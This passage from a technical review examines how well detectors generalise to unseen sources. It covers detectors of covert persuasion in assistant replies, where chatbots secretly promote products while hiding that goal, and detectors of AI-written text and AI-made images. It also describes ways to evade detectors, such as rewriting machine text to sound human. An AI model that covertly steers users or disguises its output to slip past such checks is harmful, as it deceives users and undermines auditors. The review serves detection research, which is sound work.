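A high score from any detector shows that TV is large, but a low score may just reflect a poor detector. It is therefore useful to train on the hidden style itself, as Jiang and colleagues did for every style. The table gives the attribution detector's AUROC in per cent on open-source replies, with training sets of equal size.

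| Trained on | Overt | Neutral adviser | Caring friend | Plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 93.8 | 59.2 | 88.3 | 48.0 |
| Neutral adviser | 57.9 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 92.8 |
| Caring friend | 72.9 | 80.5 | 99.5 | 59.3 |
| Plain facts | 45.9 | 79.8 | 53.2 | 99.6 |
| All styles except the one tested | 63.9 | 81.7 | 94.7 | 79.8 |

Training on plain facts raised the score on them from 48.0% to 99.6%. The corresponding rise for the neutral adviser was from 59.2% to 95.3%, which by the formula requires a TV of at least about 0.69. The texts therefore contained a signal, and the detector trained on overt manipulation failed to generalise to them.

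It is less clear that the signal comes from the hidden goal. The pushes without a goal came from assistants that had no instruction to sound neutral, friendly or factual, so a detector trained on plain-facts pushes could succeed by recognising the plain-facts style. On the diagonal of the table, all three hiding styles were easier to attribute than overt pushes once the detector had trained on them, although a hidden goal ought to be harder to find than an open one. This also suggests that the detector may be recognising style. A fair test would add pushes from assistants told to write plain facts but given no goal. If the detector flagged those too, it would wrongly flag honest operators who prefer a sober tone.

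*WILDS* describes a case where training on the target group did not help. Models used records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and locations, and models trained specifically on the groups with the lowest accuracy did no better on them. *WILDS* concludes that the records for those groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, and a classifier cannot recover information missing from its data.

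For covert attribution, more varied training data helped only when it included some form of hiding. When Jiang and colleagues trained on a same-sized mixture of all four goal levels, the AUROC on covert replies from closed-source models rose from 53.3% to 84.3%. But that mixture included covert replies, so the test no longer used an unseen style. Without the covert level, the AUROC on the open-source models was 59.5%, slightly below the 61.2% from overt training alone. Training on the caring-friend and plain-facts styles as well as overt replies did better, reaching 81.7% on the neutral adviser.

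### What human readers and other detectors add

Two human annotators judged 50 covert pushes in the neutral-adviser style and got 56% and 66% right. The overt-trained detector scored 58% on the same items. A detector trained on this style reached an AUROC of 95.3%, so the examples do contain a signal that people can miss. With only 50 items, the annotators' 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 42% to 69% and 52% to 78%.

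Larger studies also suggest that people's failure to detect a signal is weak evidence that it is absent. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book, most of them through a chatbot, while the system secretly promoted certain titles. Each participant's score was the share of the titles they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. The average was 17.9% when the chatbot had instructions to persuade, and 9.5% when it also had to conceal this. Under concealment, most participants noticed no bias, but those who did averaged 68.0%. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority vote of five frequent users of language models misjudged only one of 300 articles as human- or machine-written. That is a different task, but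 it shows how much a result can depend on the readers' experience.

Another way to check whether texts contain a detectable signal is to run a different detector on them. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested detectors of advertisements that a language model had worked into a chatbot's answers. They changed the generator, the advertising style or both, while keeping the product, query and original answer the same. Subtle advertisements with rational arguments were the hardest to detect. A small classifier that judged pairs of sentences found 93.8% of advertisements in the baseline, 87.1% with new generators, 70.9% with this subtle style and 62.7% with both changes. A classifier that labelled each word or word fragment as part of an advertisement or not fell only from 99.8% to 98.9% with both changes. Both classifiers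 were trained on the same collection of answers, so the sentence classifier's misses were not due to a lack of signal in the texts or of suitable training examples.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that even when single texts from two sources are almost indistinguishable, the sources become easier to tell apart as a detector receives more texts from the same source. The paper gives the example of deciding whether a social media account belongs to a person or a bot. An auditor with hundreds of conversations from one airline could similarly look for a consistent bias towards vouchers, even if no single reply reveals the goal.

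## Detectors of AI-written text tested across prompts, models and subjects

Researchers can label texts for testing AI-text detectors without having to judge each one. A news article they generate with a model is machine-written, and one published before ChatGPT appeared is almost certainly human-written. They can therefore produce labelled text for any combination of model, prompt and subject, and test a detector on all of them. Human-written texts serve as the negatives, as harmless items do in tests of safety classifiers, so a false positive is a human-written text that the detector labels as machine-written.

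### Reading a transfer matrix

Xia and colleagues trained two detectors on each of their 168 combinations, one starting from XLM-RoBERTa and the other from DeBERTa-v3, two small language models that researchers often adapt to classify text. The training data for each combination was 1,500 human texts and 1,500 machine-written texts on the same topics. Before training, they deleted bullet points, other formatting and openings such as "Certainly!" because a detector could use these as a shortcut.

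They arranged the accuracies in square tables, called transfer matrices, with one row for each training set and one column for each test set.

| Matrix | What changes | What stays the same | Number per architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | way of prompting | model and subject | 28 |
| 7×7 | model | subject and plain prompt | 4 |
| 4×4 | subject | model and plain prompt | 7 |

The 7×7 matrices are first-tier tests, and the 4×4 matrices are third-tier tests. The 6×6 matrices are harder to place because two of their prompts would also fit the second tier. One asks the model to imitate the style of a human text, a technique that Xia and colleagues took from research on evading detectors. The other has the model revise its text, for at most three rounds, until it judges the result to sound more human than the original. Some of the other prompts are ordinary, such as a request with a title and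 a length, or the same request with "let's think step by step" added.

Let A(i, j) be the accuracy of a detector trained on i and tested on j. A cell on the diagonal, A(i, i), is the detector's baseline, and any other cell in its row shows the effect of a single change. The diagonal cell in the column, A(j, j), serves as the matched control, so the generalisation gap splits into two parts:

A(i, i) − A(i, j) = [A(i, i) − A(j, j)] + [A(j, j) − A(i, j)]

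- A(i, i) − A(j, j) is the part due to the difficulty of the new texts.
- A(j, j) − A(i, j) is the part due to their unfamiliarity.

The largest gap in the study came from a change of subject. Detectors trained on abstracts of scientific papers averaged about 99% accuracy on other abstracts but only 57% on news articles, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on news were almost 100% accurate on news, so difficulty accounts for about −1 point of the gap and unfamiliarity for about 43 points. The accuracy figures don't show whether the detectors trained on abstracts mistook human-written news for AI text, missed machine-written news, or both.

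Detectors trained on product reviews or answers to questions did better on news than those trained on abstracts, so a single figure for "generalisation to news" would depend heavily on the training subject.

Changing the prompt had smaller effects, except for the prompt that gives the model three human texts as examples. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when detectors were trained without this prompt and tested on it, or trained on it and tested on the others. Some of the texts were hard to classify even for detectors trained on the same kind of text. When Llama 70B wrote news from three examples, detectors trained on such articles reached only 79% and 78%. But averaged over all models and subjects, the RoBERTa detectors trained on this prompt were 96% accurate on it, so most of the average loss comes from testing detectors on a prompt they were not trained on.

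Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar had the most trouble with Llama's text. Some of the loss may again arise because the text is harder to detect. On question answering, even detectors trained on Llama's own answers to plain prompts scored 89% and 85%, compared with 98% for detectors trained and tested on the smallest Qwen model. The model labelled DeepSeek is a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, so the generators are less independent than they appear from their names.

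### How far linguistic features explain the gaps

Xia and colleagues then looked for features of the language that might account for the differences. They measured 80 of them, including the share of past-tense verbs and the number of sentences with at most ten words. For each feature f, they calculated a shift between training and test data:

shift = (f in human texts − f in AI texts, training) − (f in human texts − f in AI texts, test)

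If human reviews contain on average three more short sentences than machine-written ones in the training data, but only one more in the test data, the shift is 2, and a detector that relies on short sentences has a smaller difference to detect. Xia and colleagues correlated such shifts with the accuracies in the matrices.

When the model changed, accuracy correlated most strongly with past-tense verbs for the DeBERTa detectors (0.42) and with the pronoun "it" for the RoBERTa detectors (0.39). Based on the squared correlations, these features account for about 17% and 15% of the variation in accuracy, respectively. When the prompt changed, the best feature accounted for only about 1% across all settings.

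Individual settings gave much higher correlations. For Llama's product reviews, accuracy across prompts had a correlation above 0.7 with the number of short sentences. But each setting has only 36 accuracies, so the strongest correlation among 80 unrelated features would typically be about 0.43 by chance. The result for Llama's reviews is probably not due to chance, but some of the weaker correlations may be.

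Xia and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each feature the more features a study tests. For changes of model, 15 features remained significant for DeBERTa and 28 for RoBERTa. For changes of prompt, two remained for DeBERTa and three for RoBERTa. None remained for changes of subject, which caused the largest gap. Xia and colleagues suggest that abstracts transfer badly because they contain so many passive verbs, but the correlations behind this are just under 0.3, which they class as low, and are not significant after the correction.

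The formula may hide part of the effect, because swapping the training and test data reverses the sign of the shift. If two subjects transfer equally badly in both directions, their two cells have the same accuracy and opposite shifts, so they cancel out in the correlation. The method can therefore help explain why transfer from abstracts to news is worse than the reverse, but not why both are poor. Using the absolute value of the shift would test this. Even then, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge, a correlation would not establish that the feature caused the errors. Establishing that would require changing only that feature in the test texts.

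### Detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers

The same shift can look very different when measured by accuracy and by AUROC. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained detectors on HC3, a collection of questions with answers from people and from ChatGPT. They tested the detectors on other HC3 answers and on ELI5, a collection of human answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, to which they added answers by the model Mistral-7B. They matched human and machine answers by length so that the detectors could not use length to tell them apart. DistilBERT, in the table, is another small language model.

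| Detector | AUROC on HC3 | AUROC on ELI5 | Accuracy on HC3 | Accuracy on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 96.8% | 79.7% |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 95.0% | 88.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 88.9% | 57.3% |

On ELI5, RoBERTa has the best AUROC, but DistilBERT is almost nine points more accurate because RoBERTa raises more false alarms. RoBERTa's average score for machine-written answers was still 0.999, but its average for human answers rose from 0.06 on HC3 to 0.41. Nearly all of its errors must therefore be false alarms, and its accuracy of 79.7% on a balanced test implies that it flagged about 41% of the human answers. DeBERTa flagged about 85%. DistilBERT's errors were split about evenly between false alarms and misses. It made more errors than on HC3, mostly misses, since its average score for machine-written answers fell from nearly 1 to 0.89, while its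 average for human answers rose only from 0.100 to 0.125.

Moving from HC3 to ELI5 changes both the generator and the source of the human texts. To separate these effects, Baidya and colleagues generated answers to questions from both collections with five other open-source models, which had 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. On HC3 questions, the RoBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 for all five models, so changing the generator alone did little harm. On ELI5 questions, the DeBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.499 to 0.607 for all five. They conclude that a change of domain is the main obstacle.

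This conclusion calls for some caution because the two collections are more alike than the word "domain" suggests. About 69% of the HC3 pairs come from a part named "reddit_eli5", apparently after the same forum. The detectors may have reacted to how each collection's compilers gathered and formatted the human answers rather than to the subject.

DeBERTa's results on ELI5 are also inconsistent within the study. Its AUROC is 0.876 on the full test set of Mistral answers but only 0.525 on a sample of 200 machine-written answers. Baidya and colleagues do not explain the difference, but rounding is one possible cause. If 85% of the human answers score almost the same as the machine-written ones, just below 1, and those scores count as ties, the AUROC is 0.15 + 0.85/2, or about 0.58. With enough decimal places, the same scores might still rank the answers usefully. In either case, a threshold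 of 0.5 would wrongly flag most human writers.

Baidya and colleagues also tested a simple attack in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrote 200 machine-written answers to sound more human. The light version varied the sentence length and made the tone informal. The heavy version rewrote the light version's output, removing typical AI patterns and adding small imperfections. The table gives results on HC3, with recall at a threshold of 0.5.

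| Detector | AUROC: original, light, heavy | Recall: original, light, heavy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.990, 0.991, 0.962 | 100%, 100%, 91% |
| BERT | 0.964, 0.975, 0.879 | 100%, 100%, 87% |
| DistilBERT | 0.990, 0.951, 0.857 | 99.5%, 89.5%, 67.5% |

Baidya and colleagues claim that light rewriting never lowered any detector's AUROC, but DistilBERT's result contradicts this. For most detectors, the AUROC rose a little. They suggest that the rewriting model added patterns of its own, which would make this a change of generator as well as an attack. The human answers were not rewritten, so the test can't show whether the detectors would flag people who used the same model to polish their own text. The rewriting model had no access to the detectors' scores, and an attacker who could check each version against the detector and keep the best would probably do better.

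### Leaving out one model or a whole family

The detectors above learned from a single generator. Two other studies used many generators and left some out, with results that look contradictory.

Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTrace*, compiled English and Russian texts from 38 generators in nine domains. For each of three model families (DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama), they removed the family's texts from the training data, trained a small detector on the rest, and tested it on texts from one model in that family.

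In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) took scientific papers written before ChatGPT, removed a proof or a paragraph from each, and had one of 15 models write a replacement. Their main detector, also called SnapJudge, receives an image of the typeset passage instead of its text. To test it on unseen generators, they left GPT-5.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the training data one at a time.

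| Study | Left out | Recall measured at | Recall, included in training | Recall, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolstykh and colleagues | DeepSeek family | 1% FPR | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| Tolstykh and colleagues | Mistral family | 1% FPR | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Tolstykh and colleagues | Llama family | 1% FPR | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | one model, proofs | 0.1% FPR | 88.0% | 81.2% |
| Huang and colleagues | one model, prose | 0.1% FPR | 84.7% | 80.6% |

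Text from a model family missing from the training data should be harder to detect than text from a single missing model. When Huang and colleagues left out GPT-5.1, for example, o4-mini from the same company stayed in the training data. Yet their detector lost 6.8 points on proofs, whereas the detector of Tolstykh and colleagues lost at most 1.3.

The stricter threshold could account for part of the difference. If the scores of human and machine-written proofs follow bell curves of the same width, the published recall figures at an FPR of 0.1% are enough to calculate the same detector's results on other measures.

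| Measure | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 0.1% FPR (measured) | 88.0% | 81.2% |
| Recall at 1% FPR (calculated) | 97.4% | 95.0% |
| Recall at 5% FPR (calculated) | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| AUROC (calculated) | 0.999 | 0.998 |

A change in scores that lowers the result by almost seven points at the strict threshold would lower it by just over two points at 1% and would barely change AUROC.

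But the threshold can't be the whole explanation. Tolstykh and colleagues' detector was weaker to begin with, so even at an FPR of 1% many machine-written texts scored close to its threshold. Under the same assumption, a drop in scores as large as SnapJudge's would have lowered its performance by four to eight points. Its scores evidently changed less than SnapJudge's did.

The headline result in *LLMTrace* is a loss of less than 1.5 points in F1, but F1 is an imprecise measure of the effect of an unseen generator because it also depends on false alarms. These come from the human texts, which are the same whichever generator is held out. Each test combined the human texts with the output of just one model. The published scores for DeepSeek imply roughly 14 human texts for every machine-written one, and about a quarter of the flags in that test were false alarms. The recall figures in the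 table measure the effect more directly, and they also show only small losses.

The remaining explanation is the training data, which came from 38 generators, so a detector trained without one family still has dozens of examples of how models write. The prompts also varied, and included requests to shorten, expand or restyle human texts. Tolstykh and colleagues conclude that this diversity taught the detector universal marks of machine writing. The evidence that these marks are universal is limited, since they tested only three of 14 families, and their DeepSeek test model is a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek, while other Qwen models stayed in the training data. A related detector that marks the machine-written passages within a text also did worse on the much older GPT-2 and CTRL, which were not among its training generators, than on GPT-3.5, which was.

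In the study by Huang and colleagues, ten of the 15 generators were open-source models, but all four models they left out were commercial. The remaining generators may have been poor substitutes for those four. Deciding between these explanations would require an experiment that keeps the dataset and threshold fixed and changes only the number of training generators.

The detector's input format also mattered. Huang and colleagues trained another version on LaTeX, the code mathematicians write papers in. It was slightly better than SnapJudge on familiar generators but lost 11.0 points on proofs when a generator was missing from training. They suspect it relied on coding habits, such as which of two equivalent commands a model uses to begin a formula. The two commands look identical once typeset, so SnapJudge could not learn this shortcut.

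SnapJudge also generalised well to new subjects. Although trained only on scientific papers, it flagged between 84% and 100% of machine-written texts in four public collections, including peer reviews, with an FPR of at most 0.02%. By contrast, the detectors that Xia and colleagues trained on abstracts scored 57%. SnapJudge is a much larger model and was trained on around 60,000 pairs of passages from 15 generators, whereas each of the earlier detectors was trained on 1,500 pairs from one.

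Huang and colleagues also show that a fixed threshold can be poorly suited to unfamiliar text. The makers of Pangram 4, a commercial detector, report that it catches over 99% of machine-written texts at an FPR of 0.004%, in an evaluation that excluded mathematics. On LaTeX proofs by commercial models, Pangram's own labels identified 36.3%. When Huang and colleagues reset the threshold to give an FPR of 0.1% on human passages from their dataset, the detector caught 87.5%. Part of the improvement comes from allowing more false alarms than Pangram's makers do. But the scores clearly separated most machine-written proofs from human ones, and the original threshold was too strict to catch many of them.

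### When an unseen model resembles a familiar one

A new model should be easier to detect if it writes like one in the training data. Baidya and colleagues tested this with a simpler detector, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) applied to text embeddings. When trained on Qwen2.5-7B, it transferred well to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model from the same release, with an AUROC of 0.941. When trained on Llama-2-13B, it had an AUROC of 0.992 on that model but only 0.818 on Llama-3.1-8B, which is from a later generation, so a shared brand name did not ensure good transfer. Xia and colleagues likewise found that Qwen and Solar texts have similar linguistic profiles, although different companies made the models, and that Llama's differ from both.

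However, resemblance between models is hard to measure in advance. Baidya and colleagues used three measures of distance to compare the internal representations of ChatGPT's answers with those of the five other models. They expected their ChatGPT-trained detectors to lose more performance on more distant models, but the correlations between distance and loss were negative, from −0.30 to −0.44. The two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT and caused some of the largest losses. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, and they rest on only five models, so the result is weak evidence that distance makes detection easier. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't skip a first-tier test because a new model appears similar to an old one.

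In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) designed a matrix around successive releases from one company. GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 wrote essays on two questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. Each detector used measures of perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. Hao calculated perplexity with the old model GPT-2 for every essay, because most of the newer models don't provide the necessary probabilities. He tested all detectors on the same 100 human essays, so differences along a row can come only from the machine-written ones. The detectors did well on essays from the models they had been trained on. With 100 essays of each kind, though, an AUROC of 0.95 has a margin of error of about 0.03, so small differences between cells mean little.

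Hao expects detectors based on such measurable features to transfer better than language models trained directly on the text, but Baidya and colleagues' results don't support this as a general rule. Their best feature-based detector, which used more than 60 features, matched RoBERTa on HC3, but its AUROC on ELI5 was 0.863, compared with RoBERTa's 0.974. An exam with fixed questions may suit feature-based detectors better, because the subject and form of the essay hardly change.

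Hao also trained a detector on essays from all the models in the matrix, so that detector's scores are baseline results. To test whether a detector trained on earlier releases works on the next one, a developer would have to train on the models up to o4-mini and test on GPT-5.

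## Image detectors and image safety filters tested on newer generators

Some image classifiers check whether a model made an image, and others check whether the image is harmful. A new generator can cause problems for both. A detector of machine-made images looks for traces left by the generator, and a new generator may leave none of the traces the detector was trained on. A safety filter classifies what the image shows, such as nudity or violence, so in principle its results shouldn't depend on how the image was made.

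### The traces that generators leave

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which dominated image generation before diffusion models, consist of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. The image-producing network enlarges a small grid of numbers in several steps, which leaves faint regular patterns in the pixels. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and remove it step by step. Many work on a compressed version of the image, and the decoder that turns it back into pixels leaves its own traces.

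Researchers call such traces fingerprints. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026) describes how to make them visible by averaging the frequency spectra of many images from one generator. A frequency spectrum shows how strongly coarse and fine patterns occur in an image. Averaging blurs out the subjects of the images and leaves the pattern that the images share.

The newest systems vary more in design. Some are multimodal language models, which process text and images in one network, and others combine a language model with a diffusion model. A detector that has learned only the fingerprints of GANs may find none in images from these systems and label them all as real. Detectors should therefore mostly err on new generators by missing fakes, while false alarms on real photographs should stay about as rare as before.

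### A new generator with everything else unchanged

The test in *GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) closely fits the first tier. They used three recent generators to make 60,000 images of ten everyday subjects, such as cats and trucks, and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. They trained 17 detectors to distinguish these images from the real ones in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of the same size and format. Then they tested the detectors on images from a fourth generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, keeping the prompt templates, processing and real test images the same. The table shows four of the detectors.

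| Detector | Recall, familiar generators | Recall, new generator | AUROC, new generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base/16 | 99.9% | 92.3% | 0.998 |
| Swin-Base | 99.9% | 91.1% | 0.997 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 98.2% | 73.3% | 0.993 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 94.7% | 58.4% | 0.999 |

Accuracy fell from 97–99.9% to 79–96%, entirely because of missed fakes. ConvNeXtV2-Base had the highest AUROC of all 17 detectors on the new generator, but also the lowest recall. It flagged only 0.01% of the real images, so its threshold was far stricter than necessary. If the scores of real and synthetic images follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flagged 1% of the real images would have caught about 95% of the new generator's images. Khan and colleagues also attribute the failure to the threshold.

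The test may be too easy because all the synthetic images were shrunk from 512 by 512 pixels in the same way, whereas the real ones came from CIFAR-10 already small. A detector could have learned to spot traces of the shrinking, which the new generator's images would also contain.

### Familiar generators with different photographs

The real photographs in a test can matter as much as the generator. Willi and colleagues trained detectors on three datasets. SynthCLIC pairs varied photographs with images that four recent diffusion models made from descriptions of those photographs. SynthBuster+ pairs photographs, mostly of outdoor and street scenes, with images from the same four models and nine older ones. CNNSpot consists mainly of GAN images, and its training set has only one generator, ProGAN.

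Their main detector is a linear classifier on the output of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They compared it with a conventional network that learns directly from the pixels. They tested both on the same dataset they were trained on, on another dataset with overlapping generators, and on another family of generators. They report mean average precision, which, like AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing would score about 0.5 on these test sets.

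| Detector and training data | SynthCLIC | SynthBuster+ | CNNSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, SynthCLIC | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| CLIP, SynthBuster+ | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| CLIP, CNNSpot | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Pixels, SynthCLIC | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Pixels, SynthBuster+ | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Pixels, CNNSpot | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.94 |

The CLIP detector trained on SynthBuster+ saw its score fall from 1.00 to 0.61 on SynthCLIC, even though its training data covered all four of SynthCLIC's generators. A detector trained on SynthCLIC scored 0.92, so SynthCLIC's difficulty explains only a small part of the drop. The SynthBuster+ detector probably learned a shortcut, since many of the real photographs in its training set are overly bright and of modest quality.

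When the generator family changed as well, most scores were close to chance. The CLIP detector trained on SynthCLIC had an AUROC of 0.094 on CNNSpot, which means that in about nine of ten pairs it rated the real photograph as more likely to be synthetic than the generated image. In SynthCLIC, higher scores were associated with clean, well-composed and technically polished images. CNNSpot's GAN images are often small and visibly flawed, so a detector that treats polish as a sign of generation would rate them as less synthetic than real photographs.

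### VIGIL's five levels

*VIGIL* (Li, Xu and Chen, 2026) presents a face-image test with five levels of increasing difficulty. The training data contain 20,000 real faces and 20,000 fakes from three older systems: StyleGAN2 (a GAN), Stable Diffusion 1.4, and SimSwap, which puts one person's face into a picture of someone else.

| Level | What is new |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only the people; the generators are those used in training |
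| 2 | Other GANs and diffusion models, such as BigGAN and SDXL |
| 3 | Other kinds of generator, including GPT-Image and the video models Sora 2 and Veo 3, and other face-swapping methods |
| 4 | Real photographs altered in part, by filling in an area or restoring a face |
| 5 | Real and fake images from social media and similar collections, with unknown generators, compression and resizing |

Their detector, also called VIGIL, is a multimodal language model that first chooses which parts of a face to inspect, then receives pixel and frequency measurements of each part before classifying the image. The table gives the average accuracy at each level, in per cent, for VIGIL and five other models. DDA, Co-SPY and AIDE are specialised image classifiers, and Veritas is another detector built on a language model. All four were trained on images from the same three generators as VIGIL. Gemini 3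 Pro, a general-purpose model, received only instructions.

| Detector | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 98.6 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| DDA | 97.8 | 94.6 | 91.9 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Veritas | 96.8 | 94.9 | 89.9 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| Co-SPY | 83.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 71.3 | 82.5 |
| AIDE | 72.3 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 67.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | 85.9 | 78.5 | 61.0 | 69.9 |

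VIGIL leads at every level, and its accuracy falls from each level to the next. But Co-SPY and AIDE did better on the new generators in level 2 than on those they were trained on. This may be because level 1 includes face swaps, which leave much of the original picture intact, while level 2 consists of fully generated images, which may be easier to recognise.

Gemini's results support this reading. Gemini was not trained on the three generators, so level 1 was no more familiar to it than level 2, but it was almost 14 points more accurate on level 2. It did worst on level 4, as did Co-SPY, AIDE and Veritas. Part of VIGIL's loss on level 4 therefore probably occurs because small edits are hard to spot. A matched control trained on such edits would show how much.

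Level 2 is closest to a first-tier test in the three-tier design. Level 4 resembles a second-tier test because it changes the kind of manipulation, but its editing tools are also new. Level 5 is a combined test, and even its real images come from new sources. VIGIL loses 12.6 points between levels 1 and 5, but these results don't show how much of that loss comes from new generators, unfamiliar photographs or compression damage.

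In a separate experiment, Li, Xu and Chen compressed the test images to a JPEG quality of 60, which reduced VIGIL's overall accuracy from 93.1% to 90.3%. The strongest blur reduced it to 87.4%. JPEG compression of this strength is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss at level 5, though images on social media often go through several rounds of processing. The level 5 average also combines very different results, from 72.2% on one of its four collections to 92.4% on another.

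The size of VIGIL's lead over Veritas also depends on the benchmark. It is 5.5 points overall on the test VIGIL's developers built, but only 1.4 points on HydraFake, which Veritas's developers built.

### Leaving out more of the generators

VIGIL trains on a fixed set of generators, whereas *UniGADD* (Tomczyk, Aghasanli and Angelov, 2026) uses leave-one-out testing with 16 generators, half of them GANs and half diffusion models. Its detector sorts real images into groups by content and appearance, then pulls most members of each group closer together. This is meant to make fakes from an unknown generator fall outside the groups. The detector labels an image as fake if it is closer to the centre of a known generator's images than to the centre of any real group.

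UniGADD reached an average accuracy of 94.29% on generators in the training data and 85.53% on the one left out. An earlier method by Ojha and colleagues, which puts a simple classifier on CLIP's features, scored 91.68% and 73.64%. A similar classifier on the features of another image model, DINOv2, scored 90.32% and 53.84%. The three detectors' accuracies are much closer on familiar generators than on new ones, so a test using only familiar generators would have missed most of the difference.

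Tomczyk and colleagues then left out between 3 and 13 generators at once, with ten random selections for each number. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the unseen generators.

| Generators left out | UniGADD | Ojha and colleagues | DINOv2 with a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 | 73.6 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 63.0 |
| 7 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 62.0 |
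| 9 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| 11 | 84.6 | 72.3 | 57.0 |
| 13 | 71.0 | 55.9 | 49.0 |

UniGADD's accuracy rises until seven generators are held out of training and is still above 83% with 11 held out. The expected decline, a drop of almost 14 points, appears only when three generators remain for training. Random selection may explain some of the variation, since each row averages over different held-out generators.

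The method by Ojha and colleagues does 13 points better with three generators left out than with one, which is harder to explain. With three, five or nine left out, UniGADD has practically no advantage over it, so the second experiment doesn't reproduce UniGADD's lead of almost 12 points in the leave-one-out test.

Results in the appendix raise further doubts. In one test with 40 groups, the number used in the main experiments, accuracy on unseen generators is only 54.0%. In another, the complete training method scores 61.2%, while two versions that each omit part of it score 71.4% and 73.0%. Tomczyk and colleagues do not explain why these figures are so far below 85.53%.

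UniGADD did worst on Stable Diffusion 1.4, at 74.25%, even though version 1.5 was still in the training data. As with the text detectors, detection did not transfer reliably between generators that shared a name.

### One detector on six collections

*Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (Qin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on six public test collections. The table gives the accuracy of four of these detectors in per cent. SAFE was trained only on images from ProGAN, and B-Free only on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Community Forensics and the paper's own detector, GAPL, were trained on images from about 4,700 generators.

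| Test collection | SAFE | B-Free | Community Forensics | GAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForenSynths | 96.2 | 81.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 |
| UniversalFakeDetect | 95.7 | 87.1 | 94.0 | 97.2 |
| GenImage | 95.5 | 87.3 | 84.0 | 96.7 |
| Synthbuster | 44.7 | 94.9 | 87.0 | 91.1 |
| Chameleon | 59.2 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 71.0 |
| Community Forensics test set | 50.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 89.4 |
| Average | 73.6 | 85.0 | 86.9 | 90.4 |

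SAFE is close to guessing on the last three collections, so a developer who tested it only on the first three would wrongly conclude that it works on almost any generator. A new threshold would not help much, because SAFE's average precision on the last three is only between 45% and 51%. The detectors in *GenSyn10* failed differently, since they still ranked the images almost perfectly.

SAFE scored 95.7% on UniversalFakeDetect and 44.7% on Synthbuster. Both contain diffusion images, so the switch from GANs to diffusion models cannot fully explain the gap. File processing is a plausible cause. In a separate test on GenImage, Qin and colleagues found that even mild JPEG compression reduced SAFE's performance to near chance. If a collection contains compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes, a detector can also use compression to tell them apart.

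GAPL's average of 90.4% includes results on generators that also appear in its training data, though Qin and colleagues say that more than half of the test generators do not. On Chameleon, whose generators are unknown, GAPL reached only 71.0% and did worse than B-Free, which was trained on a single generator.

Training on more generators does not always make a detector better. Qin and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of images from one to eight generators, and on another set from thousands. Accuracy on validation images fell as the variety grew, and a classifier on fixed CLIP features did worse than a network with all its layers trainable. When they retrained Co-SPY on GAPL's data, its average accuracy on four collections was 50.4%, compared with about 74% for the original version trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Tolstykh and colleagues attributed their detector's robustness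 to the variety of 38 text generators, but an image detector evidently also needs a design that can handle such variety.

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that images from multimodal language models were harder to detect than those from diffusion models, even for commercial detectors. Retraining detectors on such images helped, but the improvement carried over poorly from one multimodal model to another. The retrained detectors also missed more images from these models when the prompts were longer and more detailed, which did not happen with diffusion models. A first-tier test with short prompts could therefore overestimate how well a detector handles a new generator.

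### Filters for harmful images

The first change of image source for harmful-image filters was from photographs to AI-generated images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested several filters on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. The filters were less effective on generated images because these differed from photographs in quality, style and layout.

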